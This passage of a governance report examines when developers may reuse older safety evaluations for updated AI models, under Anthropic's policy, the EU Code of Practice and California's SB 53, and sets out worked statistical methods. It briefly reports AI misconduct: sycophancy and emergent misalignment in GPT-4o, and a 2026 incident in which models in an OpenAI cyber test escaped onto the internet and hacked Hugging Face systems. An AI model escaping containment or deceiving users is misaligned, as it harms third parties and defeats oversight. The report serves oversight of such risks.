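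|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | It met neither condition for being notably more capable | Automated tests, including for dangerous capabilities |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | It is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which reached no critical level | Tests of content safety and child safety, and red-teaming |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | It brings no meaningful new capabilities | Tests of content safety and child safety, and red-teaming |

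The reasoning is strongest for Gemini 3 Flash. If a more capable model can't do something dangerous, a less capable one probably can't either. But the model has to be less capable in each dangerous field, not just on average, because a smaller and newer model might still be better at, for example, finding software flaws. The argument also applies only to capability, since a weaker model can be more willing to deceive or to help with a harmful request.

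For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind relied on the model's predecessor, 3.7 Flash. A new model usually improves on its predecessor in some way, so the case depends on showing that none of the improvements matter for the critical levels. Google DeepMind found that the new model's content safety was similar or better. This is useful evidence about how the model responds to ordinary harmful requests, but not about whether it has become better at planning a cyberattack. Comparing the two models on cyber and biology tasks would support the conclusion much more directly.

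Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.1 were closer to that kind of bridge, though its rule did not require them. Anthropic also relied on Opus 4 partly for a precaution, keeping that model's stricter safeguards for Opus 4.1. The riskier part of the inference was that Opus 4.1 didn't need the next, still stricter level.

Google DeepMind had assessed Gemini 3.7 Flash directly, so the 3.8 Flash card is only one step removed from that evidence. If a later model relied on the 3.8 Flash card, it would be two steps removed, and a small increase could go unnoticed at each step. Anthropic's old rule prevented this by requiring every new model to be compared with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment.

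### What compute, time and test scores miss

The amount of compute used to update a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. The fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o used a tiny fraction of the compute of its original training. Compute also doesn't reflect improvements to the harness, such as the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

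An interval in months has the advantage that anyone can check whether the developer kept to it. It also catches gradual improvements in tools that no single release would bring to the developer's attention. Its weakness is that the amount of progress in a month can change. In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year, and 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles. These are the growth factors that follow:

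| Annual growth in effective compute | Growth in six months | Time to grow fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 81-fold | 9-fold | 3.8 months |

At the slower pace, Anthropic's old six-month condition would have triggered a test before the fourfold condition did. At the faster pace, a developer that tested only every six months would allow a ninefold increase between tests, more than the sixfold buffer Anthropic originally wanted. A fixed interval therefore gives the least protection when AI is speeding up AI research, which is one of the dangers these frameworks are supposed to detect.

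Test scores reflect actual gains in ability, whatever produced them, but only on the tasks in the test and only until models approach the maximum score. In the example where each doubling of effective compute adds five points, a fourfold increase adds ten. A model that scores 94 out of 100 can gain at most six points, so no improvement, however large, could reach the trigger. Opus 4.6 was nearly in this position on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability.

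In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, so that it wouldn't have to rely on those assessments alone. This was a sensible fallback, because it is easier to see that a model is more capable overall than to show that it has stayed below a particular threshold. Deciding whether a model is "clearly" more capable still requires judgment, however.

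### When staff judgement is the trigger

Judgement can catch problems that measurements miss. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But the people judging usually work for the company that wants to release the model, and they may disagree with outsiders about when a threshold has been crossed.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress in AI, is a recent example. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, writing that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the revised definition, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI dramatically sped up progress but other causes slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant.

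On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the disclosure, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

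In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic recognised this almost four months late. METR's own estimate of the acceleration was too uncertain to show whether they had.

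A company can act on a judgement like this before a test confirms the danger, which is especially useful when the old tests no longer distinguish between models. But outsiders have little to check the judgement against. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's public assessment, saying the information could help other AI developers.

### Flexible rules and who applies them

Anthropic's main argument for flexible rules is that specific ones become outdated. When it loosened its policy in 2024, it said that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that a predefined test might miss a new risk or be stricter than necessary. A developer required to run a set list of tests might spend weeks on an obsolete benchmark and neglect a new way of using its model. The ARC-AGI-3 results and the saturated biology tests support this argument.

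Critics object that flexibility makes the company's promises hard to rely on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes flexibility as the basic design principle of version 3.0 and argues that the change from version 2.2 broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one reader recalled Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. These complaints are more about the policy as a whole than its rules for retesting, but the fourfold and six-month conditions were among the terms Anthropic gave up.

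Anthropic also had considerable discretion under the old rule, since it chose the tests and had not settled how to measure effective compute. But outsiders could at least check whether six months had passed. Under the new policy, they can still check the time between Risk Reports, but they can't check whether a model is "significantly more capable" without a definition of the term. A company about to release a model has a commercial reason to find the difference in capability small. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also determines which internal models pose enough additional risk to belong in a report.

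Anthropic has some checks on these decisions. Its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic must arrange an external review if the Trust requests one, though the review need not be public. Otherwise, external review is required only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research, and the public version omits information that outside researchers need to judge the conclusions.

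About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not assess whether its substantive conclusions were right, so Anthropic could pass the review even if it had wrongly decided that a new model was too similar to an old one to need its own analysis.

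## What the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 require when a model changes

In the European Union and California, the law also affects when a developer can rely on an old assessment. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. A provider can help show that it meets these duties by signing and following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), but this is not conclusive evidence. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind the Code's July 2025 Safety and Security chapter. California's SB 53 is binding on the largest developers but is much less detailed than the Code.

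### Parts of an assessment that are "still appropriate"

A developer that has signed the Code must complete a full assessment before placing a model on the EU market. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Every assessment must cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer submits the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules.

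Under the Code, the developer does not have to duplicate parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Measure 1.2, the operative provision, applies this rule to previous assessments of the same model. Versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards count as the same model, so an update clearly qualifies. The recital that explains the rule is worded more broadly and could include an assessment of a predecessor. A developer that carries results over to a newly trained model has to rely on the recital or argue that the new model is a version of the old one.

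The Code does not define "still appropriate". Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but the Code gives no test for when an old result stops being suitable.

Some parts of an old study are easy to classify as dependent on a model or independent of it. In the 2025 wet-lab trial, for example, the results for novices without AI do not depend on any language model, while the results for those with model access do. The Code makes a similar distinction by having developers gather "model-independent information" that can inform the assessment of several models.

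The Code does not require a human uplift study or a model organism exercise for any particular model. It lists both only as example methods, alongside benchmarks and red-teaming. However, evaluations must be rigorous and at least state of the art, so a developer may find it hard to justify using benchmarks alone where they predict uplift poorly. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. The wet-lab trial took more than a year of work, so a developer that wants such evidence at release will usually have to take it from an earlier model.

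### The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A separate and stricter rule lets a developer skip some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer compares the models one risk at a time, so a new model can qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. The comparison is between specific versions, so a product name alone does not identify the reference model.

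Under the Code, a model can be the reference for a given risk if it meets these conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed the full assessment, the developer has judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) and safeguards. Developers can assume this for their own models. For another company's model, they can assume it only if they have everything they would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
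- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
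- No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

The developer also has to allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference.

The exception for older models is generous. GPT-4o was already in ChatGPT in April 2025, so OpenAI could meet the prior-assessment condition without having put the model through the process the Code now requires. OpenAI would still have to choose a particular version of GPT-4o and have no reason to consider that version's risks unacceptable.

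The benchmark condition gives little protection if both models score near the maximum. However, the requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out such a test if a harder one exists.

The condition about known differences is also weak because a developer that tests only capability may know of no difference in propensities simply because it has not looked for one. The safety margin should cover this ignorance too, but the Code does not specify how wide the margin must be.

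### What passing the test excuses

Most of the exemptions in the Code concern what outsiders can test or read.

| Duty | Effect of passing |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | Not required for that risk |
| Give independent evaluators free access to the model after release | Not required for that risk |
| Send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months | Not required if the model passes for every identified risk |
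| Publish a summary of the Model Report | Not required if the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Publish a summary of the developer's safety framework | Not required if all the developer's models are similarly safe or safer |

The developer must still complete the rest of the full assessment, run its own evaluations and justify the comparison in its Model Report. Passing therefore does not by itself excuse the developer from a new uplift study that the assessment would otherwise require.

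But passing means that some of the people most likely to notice a bad comparison may not get the chance. Outside evaluators need not test the new model, and only the AI Office is sure to receive the developer's reasons for thinking it safe, because the public may never see a summary of them.

If a reference model no longer qualifies as one, the Code gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the steps it skipped. The developer does not automatically have to withdraw the newer model during that time, but it must act if it no longer considers the risks acceptable.

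### When a Model Report needs updating

In each Model Report, the developer must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that relied on the 2025 wet-lab trial might write that its justification would fail if an agent could do the trial's computer work without the user's help. A condition written down in advance is harder to explain away, as are the pass marks in an FDA change control plan.

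A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will do so. The cause might be further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute, which is the computing power a model uses to produce its answers.
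- The model's uses, or the systems that include it, have changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments have materially undermined an evaluation's external validity (how well its results predict behaviour outside the test), materially improved the best evaluation methods, or otherwise suggested that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

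These grounds cover most of the ways results became outdated in the earlier cases. If a developer had based a safety argument on GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, the discovery of a better harness would be a reason for an update. An incident at one company could also require another company to reconsider its own model if the two models were similar enough.

When a deliberate change to a model triggers a report update, the developer must complete the new assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. If something else triggers the update, the developer has a reasonable amount of time after learning of the problem. In both cases, the duty depends on what the developer has grounds to believe. A developer with mostly favourable test results, as OpenAI had for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, could honestly conclude that its existing justification still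 held.

To help developers notice such changes, the Code requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. Developers choose the trigger points, which might depend on time, training compute, inference compute or who has access. These tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for a full evaluation, but their results may lead to one.

The separate transparency chapter also requires developers to update a model's documentation for new versions and to keep the earlier documentation for ten years after placing the model on the market. The earlier documentation could help establish which version an old result described. Alexander Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the chapter in an unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice* (2025).

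A developer must also update the Model Reports of its most capable models at least every six months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The Code allows three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

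Risk could increase even when the exception for unchanged models applies, because people may learn to do more with the same model. The developer would then have to notice that its justification no longer held and update the report for that reason.

The six-month deadline may also rarely apply to a developer that releases a stronger model every three months. Its older models may no longer be among its most capable by the time an update is due, even if many people still use them.

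### An update with slightly higher scores and one new tool

Suppose a developer has fully assessed version A of a chat model, with external evaluators and a human uplift study. Version B has had a little more post-training and has one new tool for running programs on a computer without internet access. In this example, each benchmark has 400 questions or tasks, and a higher score means greater potential for harm.

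| Risk | Version A | Version B | What the tool could change | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 35% | 35% | Very little | Probably passes |
| Biological weapons | 61% | 62% | B could run design software instead of explaining how to use it | Probably fails |
| Cyberattacks | 40% | 44% | B could test and correct attack code instead of only writing it | Fails |
| Loss of control | 20% | 20% | B could carry out more tasks without supervision | Depends on the safeguards around the tool |

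The one-point rise in the biology score could easily be due to chance. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true change is about −6 to +8 points. The scores give no good reason to think B is more capable, but they don't rule it out.

If a negligible margin of error meant the benchmark's own random error, a developer could make the test easier to pass by using fewer questions. The required safety margin implies that using fewer questions should make it harder to pass. A sensible developer would use an equivalence test, as in an uplift trial. To rule out a rise of five points with these scores, each version would need to answer about 1,140 questions. Fewer would usually be enough if both versions answered the same questions and the developer compared their results question by question.

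The four-point rise on cyber tasks might also be due to chance. B would probably fail for this risk even with equal scores, because the ability to test attack code is a known difference that could foreseeably make attacks easier.

The developer might have avoided this if it had tested A with the same tool. The Code treats a version with different tools as a separate version, so A with the tool could be the reference if the full assessment and Model Report had covered it. Testing a model with tools it doesn't have yet makes the first evaluation more expensive but may let the developer use the result for longer.

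Without such a test, the developer would need external evaluators for biology and cyberattacks, unless it searched properly and couldn't find qualified ones. It could not use the comparison to avoid the six-monthly report, since B would have to pass for every risk. The developer would also have to complete a new assessment before releasing B, because the tool is a deliberate change that probably undermines part of A's justification.

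The new assessment could reuse the manipulation results and the uplift study's results for people without AI, which are probably still appropriate. The uplift figure is harder to reuse. If many participants failed because they could not use the design software, B might now do that step for them, and a one-point change on a biology benchmark would be weak evidence of the effect on uplift.

### Why a stronger successor usually fails the comparison

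Developers normally train a successor to be more capable than its predecessor, so it will probably score higher on some relevant benchmark. The allowance for minor increases would be hard to apply to a major new model. The comparison is better suited to a model such as Gemini 3 Flash, which Google DeepMind judged less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, a model that had already been assessed.

A developer whose successor model fails must complete the full assessment without the exemptions. It can reuse old results only if they are parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The Code sets detailed conditions for deciding whether outsiders must test a new model, but it doesn't define "still appropriate", which determines whether a developer must repeat its most expensive studies. It would make more sense to explain that phrase in at least as much detail, because an old uplift study may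 be the main evidence that a model is safe.

When a developer judges whether a risk is acceptable, the Code requires it to include a safety margin that accounts for later gains in capability, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and how accurate similar assessments have been. The margin would need to be wide for a null result from an uplift trial. The developer must also give the AI Office all relevant evaluation results, with comparisons between versions.

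A developer could also use the conditions for a similarly safe model as a checklist, even if it expects the successor not to meet them. If the successor scored higher on cyber evaluations, the developer would need to replace the old cyber results, but the higher score alone would not invalidate the manipulation results. If the successor could cause harm in a new way, the developer would need new evidence even if no score had changed.

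### Whether a model that passed by comparison can be a reference

The Code does not settle whether a developer can use version B as the reference for version C if B itself passed by comparison with version A. A reference placed on the market since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and B arguably has, because the developer did everything required for it. However, the provision for a reference that loses its status refers to completing the "exempted" parts of the assessment, which suggests that B's assessment was never complete.

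The stricter reading fits the Code's purpose better, because otherwise C could reach the market without external evaluators having tested either B or C. A chain could also prolong reliance on a bad reference. If A lost its status, the developer would have six months to resolve B's position, and might then claim another six months for C. The developer can avoid both problems by comparing C directly with A, which would also make a series of small increases easier to see.

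### The dispute over six-monthly reporting

While the Code was still in draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* criticised fixed reporting intervals. This position paper, which is in the German parliament's lobby register and names no author, argues for lighter duties on model providers. The Code's second draft would have made developers report every six months on whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. According to the paper, the six-month schedule was not based on risk and would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing "redundant documentation". It proposed that developers report changes to their frameworks, and update Model Reports only when major shifts in a model's risk made this necessary.

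Anthropic's experience supports part of this objection, since its old three-month testing interval had made its testing less thorough. A report that repeats an unchanged assessment takes staff time without adding evidence.

A rule that depends on major shifts in risk works only if someone notices them. Anthropic discovered one of its 2026 security incidents about seven months after it happened. A fixed date gives a developer a reason to check even when it believes nothing has changed. A date is also easier to enforce, because a regulator would struggle to prove that a developer should have noticed a change in risk.

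The final text is closer to the industry position than the draft was. Developers must assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that a framework's adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The six-month interval for Model Reports remains, but only for the most capable models and with the three exceptions. The Code also lets developers refer to earlier reports and leave out duplicate work, so a report update for a model that has changed little could be short.

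These concessions resolve most of the complaint about redundancy. The remaining six-month deadline is worth the extra work because, without it, a developer could keep relying on an old assessment by not re-examining it.

### SB 53 and "substantially modified" models

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the full text of the law, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, so an update can bring a model under the law. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold after another 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

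*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

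SB 53 does not define a substantial modification. Section 22757.12 requires each large developer to describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a report. The triggers a company sets for new evaluations can therefore also affect when the law requires a report. If a developer's definition mentions only capability, a change in propensity might not require one. It is also unclear whether a new harness counts as a modification of the model.

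California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update some of SB 53's definitions. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the review covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified".

SB 53 doesn't require a new evaluation for a modified model either. In its transparency report, a large developer summarises the assessments it conducted under its framework. If the framework allows the developer to rely partly on an older model's assessment, the developer can presumably do the same in the report.

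Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or for failing to follow its own framework. The ban on misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A developer that presented an old uplift result as a measurement of its new model might break the law. It would be much safer to name the model that was tested and explain why the result still applies.

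Section 22757.12 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. As with the definition of a substantial modification, the developer has a large say in when the duty applies.

The EU and California also differ in how they treat incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped onto the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU Code gives a serious incident or near miss involving a model as an example of a reason to update that model's report. According to Pho (2026), in *California's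 first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the hack. Most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and an incident alone does not require a new transparency report.

On August 22, OpenAI asked California to add clearer duties to monitor models during training and evaluation, Diario TI reports. Adding them would require changing the law. As of mid-November 2026, there seemed to be no public enforcement action under SB 53 and no official guidance on what counts as a substantial modification.

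California still has many such details to decide, including how specific developers' frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), an independent report on implementing SB 53. To guide the reuse of evaluations, a useful framework would state which changes in training, tools or test scores count as substantial, so that outsiders could check whether a developer had applied its own rule.

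Illinois will introduce the same duty for "new or substantially modified" models in January 2028, along with annual independent audits of whether developers follow their frameworks, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. An auditor could catch a developer that ignored its own definition of a substantial modification, but a developer with a very loose definition might still pass.

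## How to build and test a justification for reuse

The EU Code and SB 53 both leave it largely to the developer to explain why an old result still applies to a changed model. A complete explanation contains:

1. The original result, with its uncertainty and the exact setup that produced it.
2. Every change since then in the model, the harness, the safeguards, the users and the test itself.
3. A reason to think that each change leaves the result standing.
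4. The bridging tests that support those reasons, with limits the developer set in advance.
5. The findings that would make the developer withdraw the claim.

The reasons are usually the hardest part of the justification, because a developer knows what it changed in training but often doesn't know how the change affected the model.

### From the tested model to the new one

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* calls the underlying question projectibility: whether a finding about cases that someone has observed supports a particular claim about cases that nobody has. It asks evaluators to describe the tested case and the new case in the same five fields:

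- **Object:** the model version, with its harness and safeguards.
- **Population:** the people and tasks, and the rule for choosing them.
- **Conditions:** the time allowed, the instructions and the settings.
- **Outcome:** what counts as success.
- **Period:** the dates that the claim covers.

Wherever the two descriptions differ, the developer needs evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

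Two sound studies can still fail to combine. Suppose a developer wants to predict novices' success, Z, from a new model's benchmark score, B, by way of D, which records whether the model's advice is workable. The correct formula is:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The sum covers both workable and unworkable advice. An old trial usually shows how often people succeed with each kind of advice, P(Z | D), but not whether that rate also depends on the model. Suppose 40% of novices with workable advice succeeded in the trial, and none succeeded without it. If benchmarks suggest that the new model will give workable advice to 80% of novices instead of 50%, the predicted success rate rises from 20% to 32%. But if the new model also explains each step more clearly, so that 60% of those with workable advice succeed, the true rate is 48%, and the prediction is too low even though the trial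 and the benchmarks were both accurate.

The paper sorts claims into supported, defeated and unresolved, using thresholds that the evaluator sets before seeing the results. The unresolved category matters most for null results. In the paper's invented example, a law firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of memos that an AI system drafts and lawyers review. One defect in 200 memos supports the claim, because the upper confidence limit is 2.35%. Two defects leave it unresolved, because the upper limit rises to 3.11%. Eighteen defeat it, because the lower limit is 5.90%.

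Developers should be equally precise in setting the conditions for withdrawing a claim. *Silent Updates* (2026) criticises governance rules for relying on terms such as "material change" without tying them to measurable changes in behaviour. It proposes that changes in capability trigger a new evaluation and that gradual changes in behaviour trigger updated documentation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluation designers to state when using their evaluation on new models remains valid and what should prompt a review. Designers may know best which parts of a study are fragile.

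### Keeping the argument up to date

According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a developer needs to recheck only the links in its justification whose object, conditions or assumptions the update changes. A developer that replaces only the harness needs new evidence about what people can do with the model in the new harness, but not about how well they do without AI. How much to retest depends on the stakes, the breadth of the claim and how much the developer knows about the change.

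Engineers already maintain similar arguments, called safety cases, for other systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that in fields such as aviation, the argument mostly stays fixed until the next design change. AI systems change more often, and a company that builds on another firm's model may not hear about the changes. Lee and colleagues therefore include a template for systems that keep evolving and propose software that updates the safety case after each round of design or testing.

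Other work suggests how to sort the old evidence. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an earlier method that marks each element of a safety argument for reuse, rechecking or revision. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), which concerns autonomous systems, each reopened part of the argument has a label showing the cost of replacing its evidence. Software can rerun the cheap checks, while people handle the complex or high-impact ones. These labels are useful for planning, but a developer shouldn't use them to decide which parts to reopen, because the parts that rest on expensive evidence, such as an uplift study, would then never be reopened.

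*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register for AI systems that ties each piece of evidence to an exact configuration, an expiry date and a list of its dependencies. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on whatever changed. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated the register in practice.

The register should work well for parts that engineers can separate, such as a tool, a filter or a grading rule. It is less suited to changes to the weights, because nobody can list in advance what depends on them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code changed its answers about marriage, and few people would have listed programming data as relevant to a test of marriage advice. After any further training, a developer should therefore reopen every claim about the model's output, even if cheap tests can settle most of them.

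### Which changes affect which claims

The table applies to reassuring claims: that a model cannot give dangerous help, that it tends to behave well, or that an audit would catch a hidden flaw. E marks entries supported by experiments or real updates, and J marks judgements.

| Change | Capability | Propensity | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | Fails (J) | Fails (J) | Fails (J) |
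| Post-training | Needs a bridging test (E) | Needs a bridging test for each behaviour (E) | Fails if the training method is new (E) |
| New tools or instructions | Fails if they help with the task (E) | Needs a bridging test (E) | Needs a bridging test (J) |
| More inference compute | Needs a bridging test (E) | Needs a bridging test (J) | Needs a bridging test (J) |
| Altered safeguards | Usually sound if the study ran without safeguards (J) | Usually sound for the model itself (J) | Usually sound for audits of the model itself (J) |
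| New users | Fails for uplift (E) | Needs a bridging test (E) | Usually sound (J) |

Even the entries marked E have limited support. The detection entry is based on AuditBench, and the entry for uplift with new users is based on two medical trials that also used different tasks. Much of the evidence on propensity comes from models that researchers deliberately trained on bad examples. The pretraining entries are judgements because developers rarely change pretraining alone, so a comparison of successive models cannot isolate its effect.

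If a study ran with safeguards on, adding a filter that can only block answers should not increase uplift. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) argues similarly that, in AI systems that analyse data, a new check that can only veto findings needs no fresh evidence because it cannot add false ones. If the developer loosens or removes a filter, this reasoning no longer applies, and neither does a low uplift figure from a study that relied on that filter.

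### Choosing a bridging test

A model's average task success is a poor bridging test for safety. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) simulated several rounds of upgrades to AI agents that control physical machines. Agents that accepted every upgrade ended with a task success rate of 72.9%, compared with 67.4% for agents whose upgrades had to pass compatibility and safety checks. But accepting every upgrade was more dangerous, because it let every unsafe upgrade into use. The checks reduced the rate of unsafe activations by 60 percentage points.

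A stable average can also hide large changes in individual answers. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average score was less than one percentage point, while scores on individual items moved by nearly seven points on average. The gains and losses had mostly cancelled out. Developers should therefore compare the old and new versions of the model item by item, and look most closely at the items most relevant to the harm in question.

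Choosing which version to release can also bias the test. If a developer trains ten candidate versions and releases the one with the lowest score on a test of dangerous knowledge, that score probably understates the version's knowledge, because it was the lowest partly by luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore requires evaluators to judge a successor independently of the scores that developers used to select it.

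Iacono suggests updating individual claims instead of whole studies, and retesting representative failures when a claim is about why a model goes wrong. For a null uplift result, this means checking whether the new version would have helped participants past the points where they got stuck.

### A reuse record for a null uplift result

In this invented example, a developer has run a trial of version 1.0 of a chat model and wants to apply the result to version 1.1, which has had more reinforcement learning on coding and long tasks. In the trial, 400 novices used only the internet and another 400 also used version 1.0. Both groups had two days to write a plan for a safe stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task.

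Sixty people succeeded without the model (15%) and 64 with it (16%). The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +6. The developer had decided beforehand that an increase of 10 points would be dangerous. The trial ruled out an increase that large, because the upper end of the interval is 4 points below it. For the result to cover later versions, any extra help they give must raise the success rate by less than 4 points.

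| Field | Trial of version 1.0 | Claim about version 1.1 | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 1.0 with web search and no filters | Version 1.1 with web search and no filters | Bridging test on saved conversations |
| Population | 800 adults without laboratory training | Adults without laboratory training | No change, and the claim excludes experts |
| Conditions | Two days, after an hour of training | The same | No change |
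| Outcome | A written plan that expert graders accept | The same | No change, and the claim excludes laboratory work |
| Period | March 2026 | November 2026 to March 2027 | Judgement that users' skill will change little by then |

For the bridging test, the developer replays the trial's saved conversations one question at a time, with version 1.1 answering. Experts compare its answers with the original ones without knowing which version wrote which. They count the participants who failed with version 1.0 but would have received materially better advice from version 1.1 at any point. Their share of the 400 participants is x.

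If nobody else would have done better, the success rate can rise by at most x, even if every one of these people would have succeeded. This is the agreement bound from the medical trials, used only for its upper limit. The developer decides in advance to reuse the result if:

6 points + upper limit of x < 10 points

If even the lower limit of x is above 4 points, it will repeat the whole study. Anything in between leaves the claim unresolved. These are three possible results:

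| Participants with better advice | x | 95% confidence interval for x | Upper limit on uplift | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5% | 0.6% to 3.2% | 9.2 points | Reuse the result |
| 12 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 5.2% | 11.2 points | Unresolved, so repeat the affected part |
| 30 | 7.5% | 5.1% to 10.5% | 16.5 points | Repeat the study |

Adding the two upper limits is a cautious way to combine them. Each limit has about a 2.5% chance of being too low, so their sum has at most about a 5% chance of being too low, provided the assumptions hold.

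With 30 participants, the developer has shown that the old trial can no longer rule out dangerous help from version 1.1, but not that version 1.1 gives such help, since many of the 30 might have failed for other reasons. Until it has a result from a new trial, it should use the safeguards it would apply if the help were dangerous. The new trial can keep the old task, instructions and grading rules, and should include version 1.0 as a third group.

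Reusing the result still depends on the experts' judgement and on users behaving the same way with both versions, as with any replayed conversation. A pilot with 40 novices could reveal whether conversations with version 1.1 go in new directions, though it would be far too small to measure uplift.

The record also lists what would make the developer withdraw the claim before it expires at the end of March 2027:

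- The developer gives version 1.1 a tool that can do part of the task.
- Someone finds a way of prompting version 1.0 that produces much better advice than participants got in the trial.
- Monitoring shows novices getting past the step where most participants failed.

The second condition concerns the old model because the trial result would then have been too low from the start.

### Drift over a series of updates

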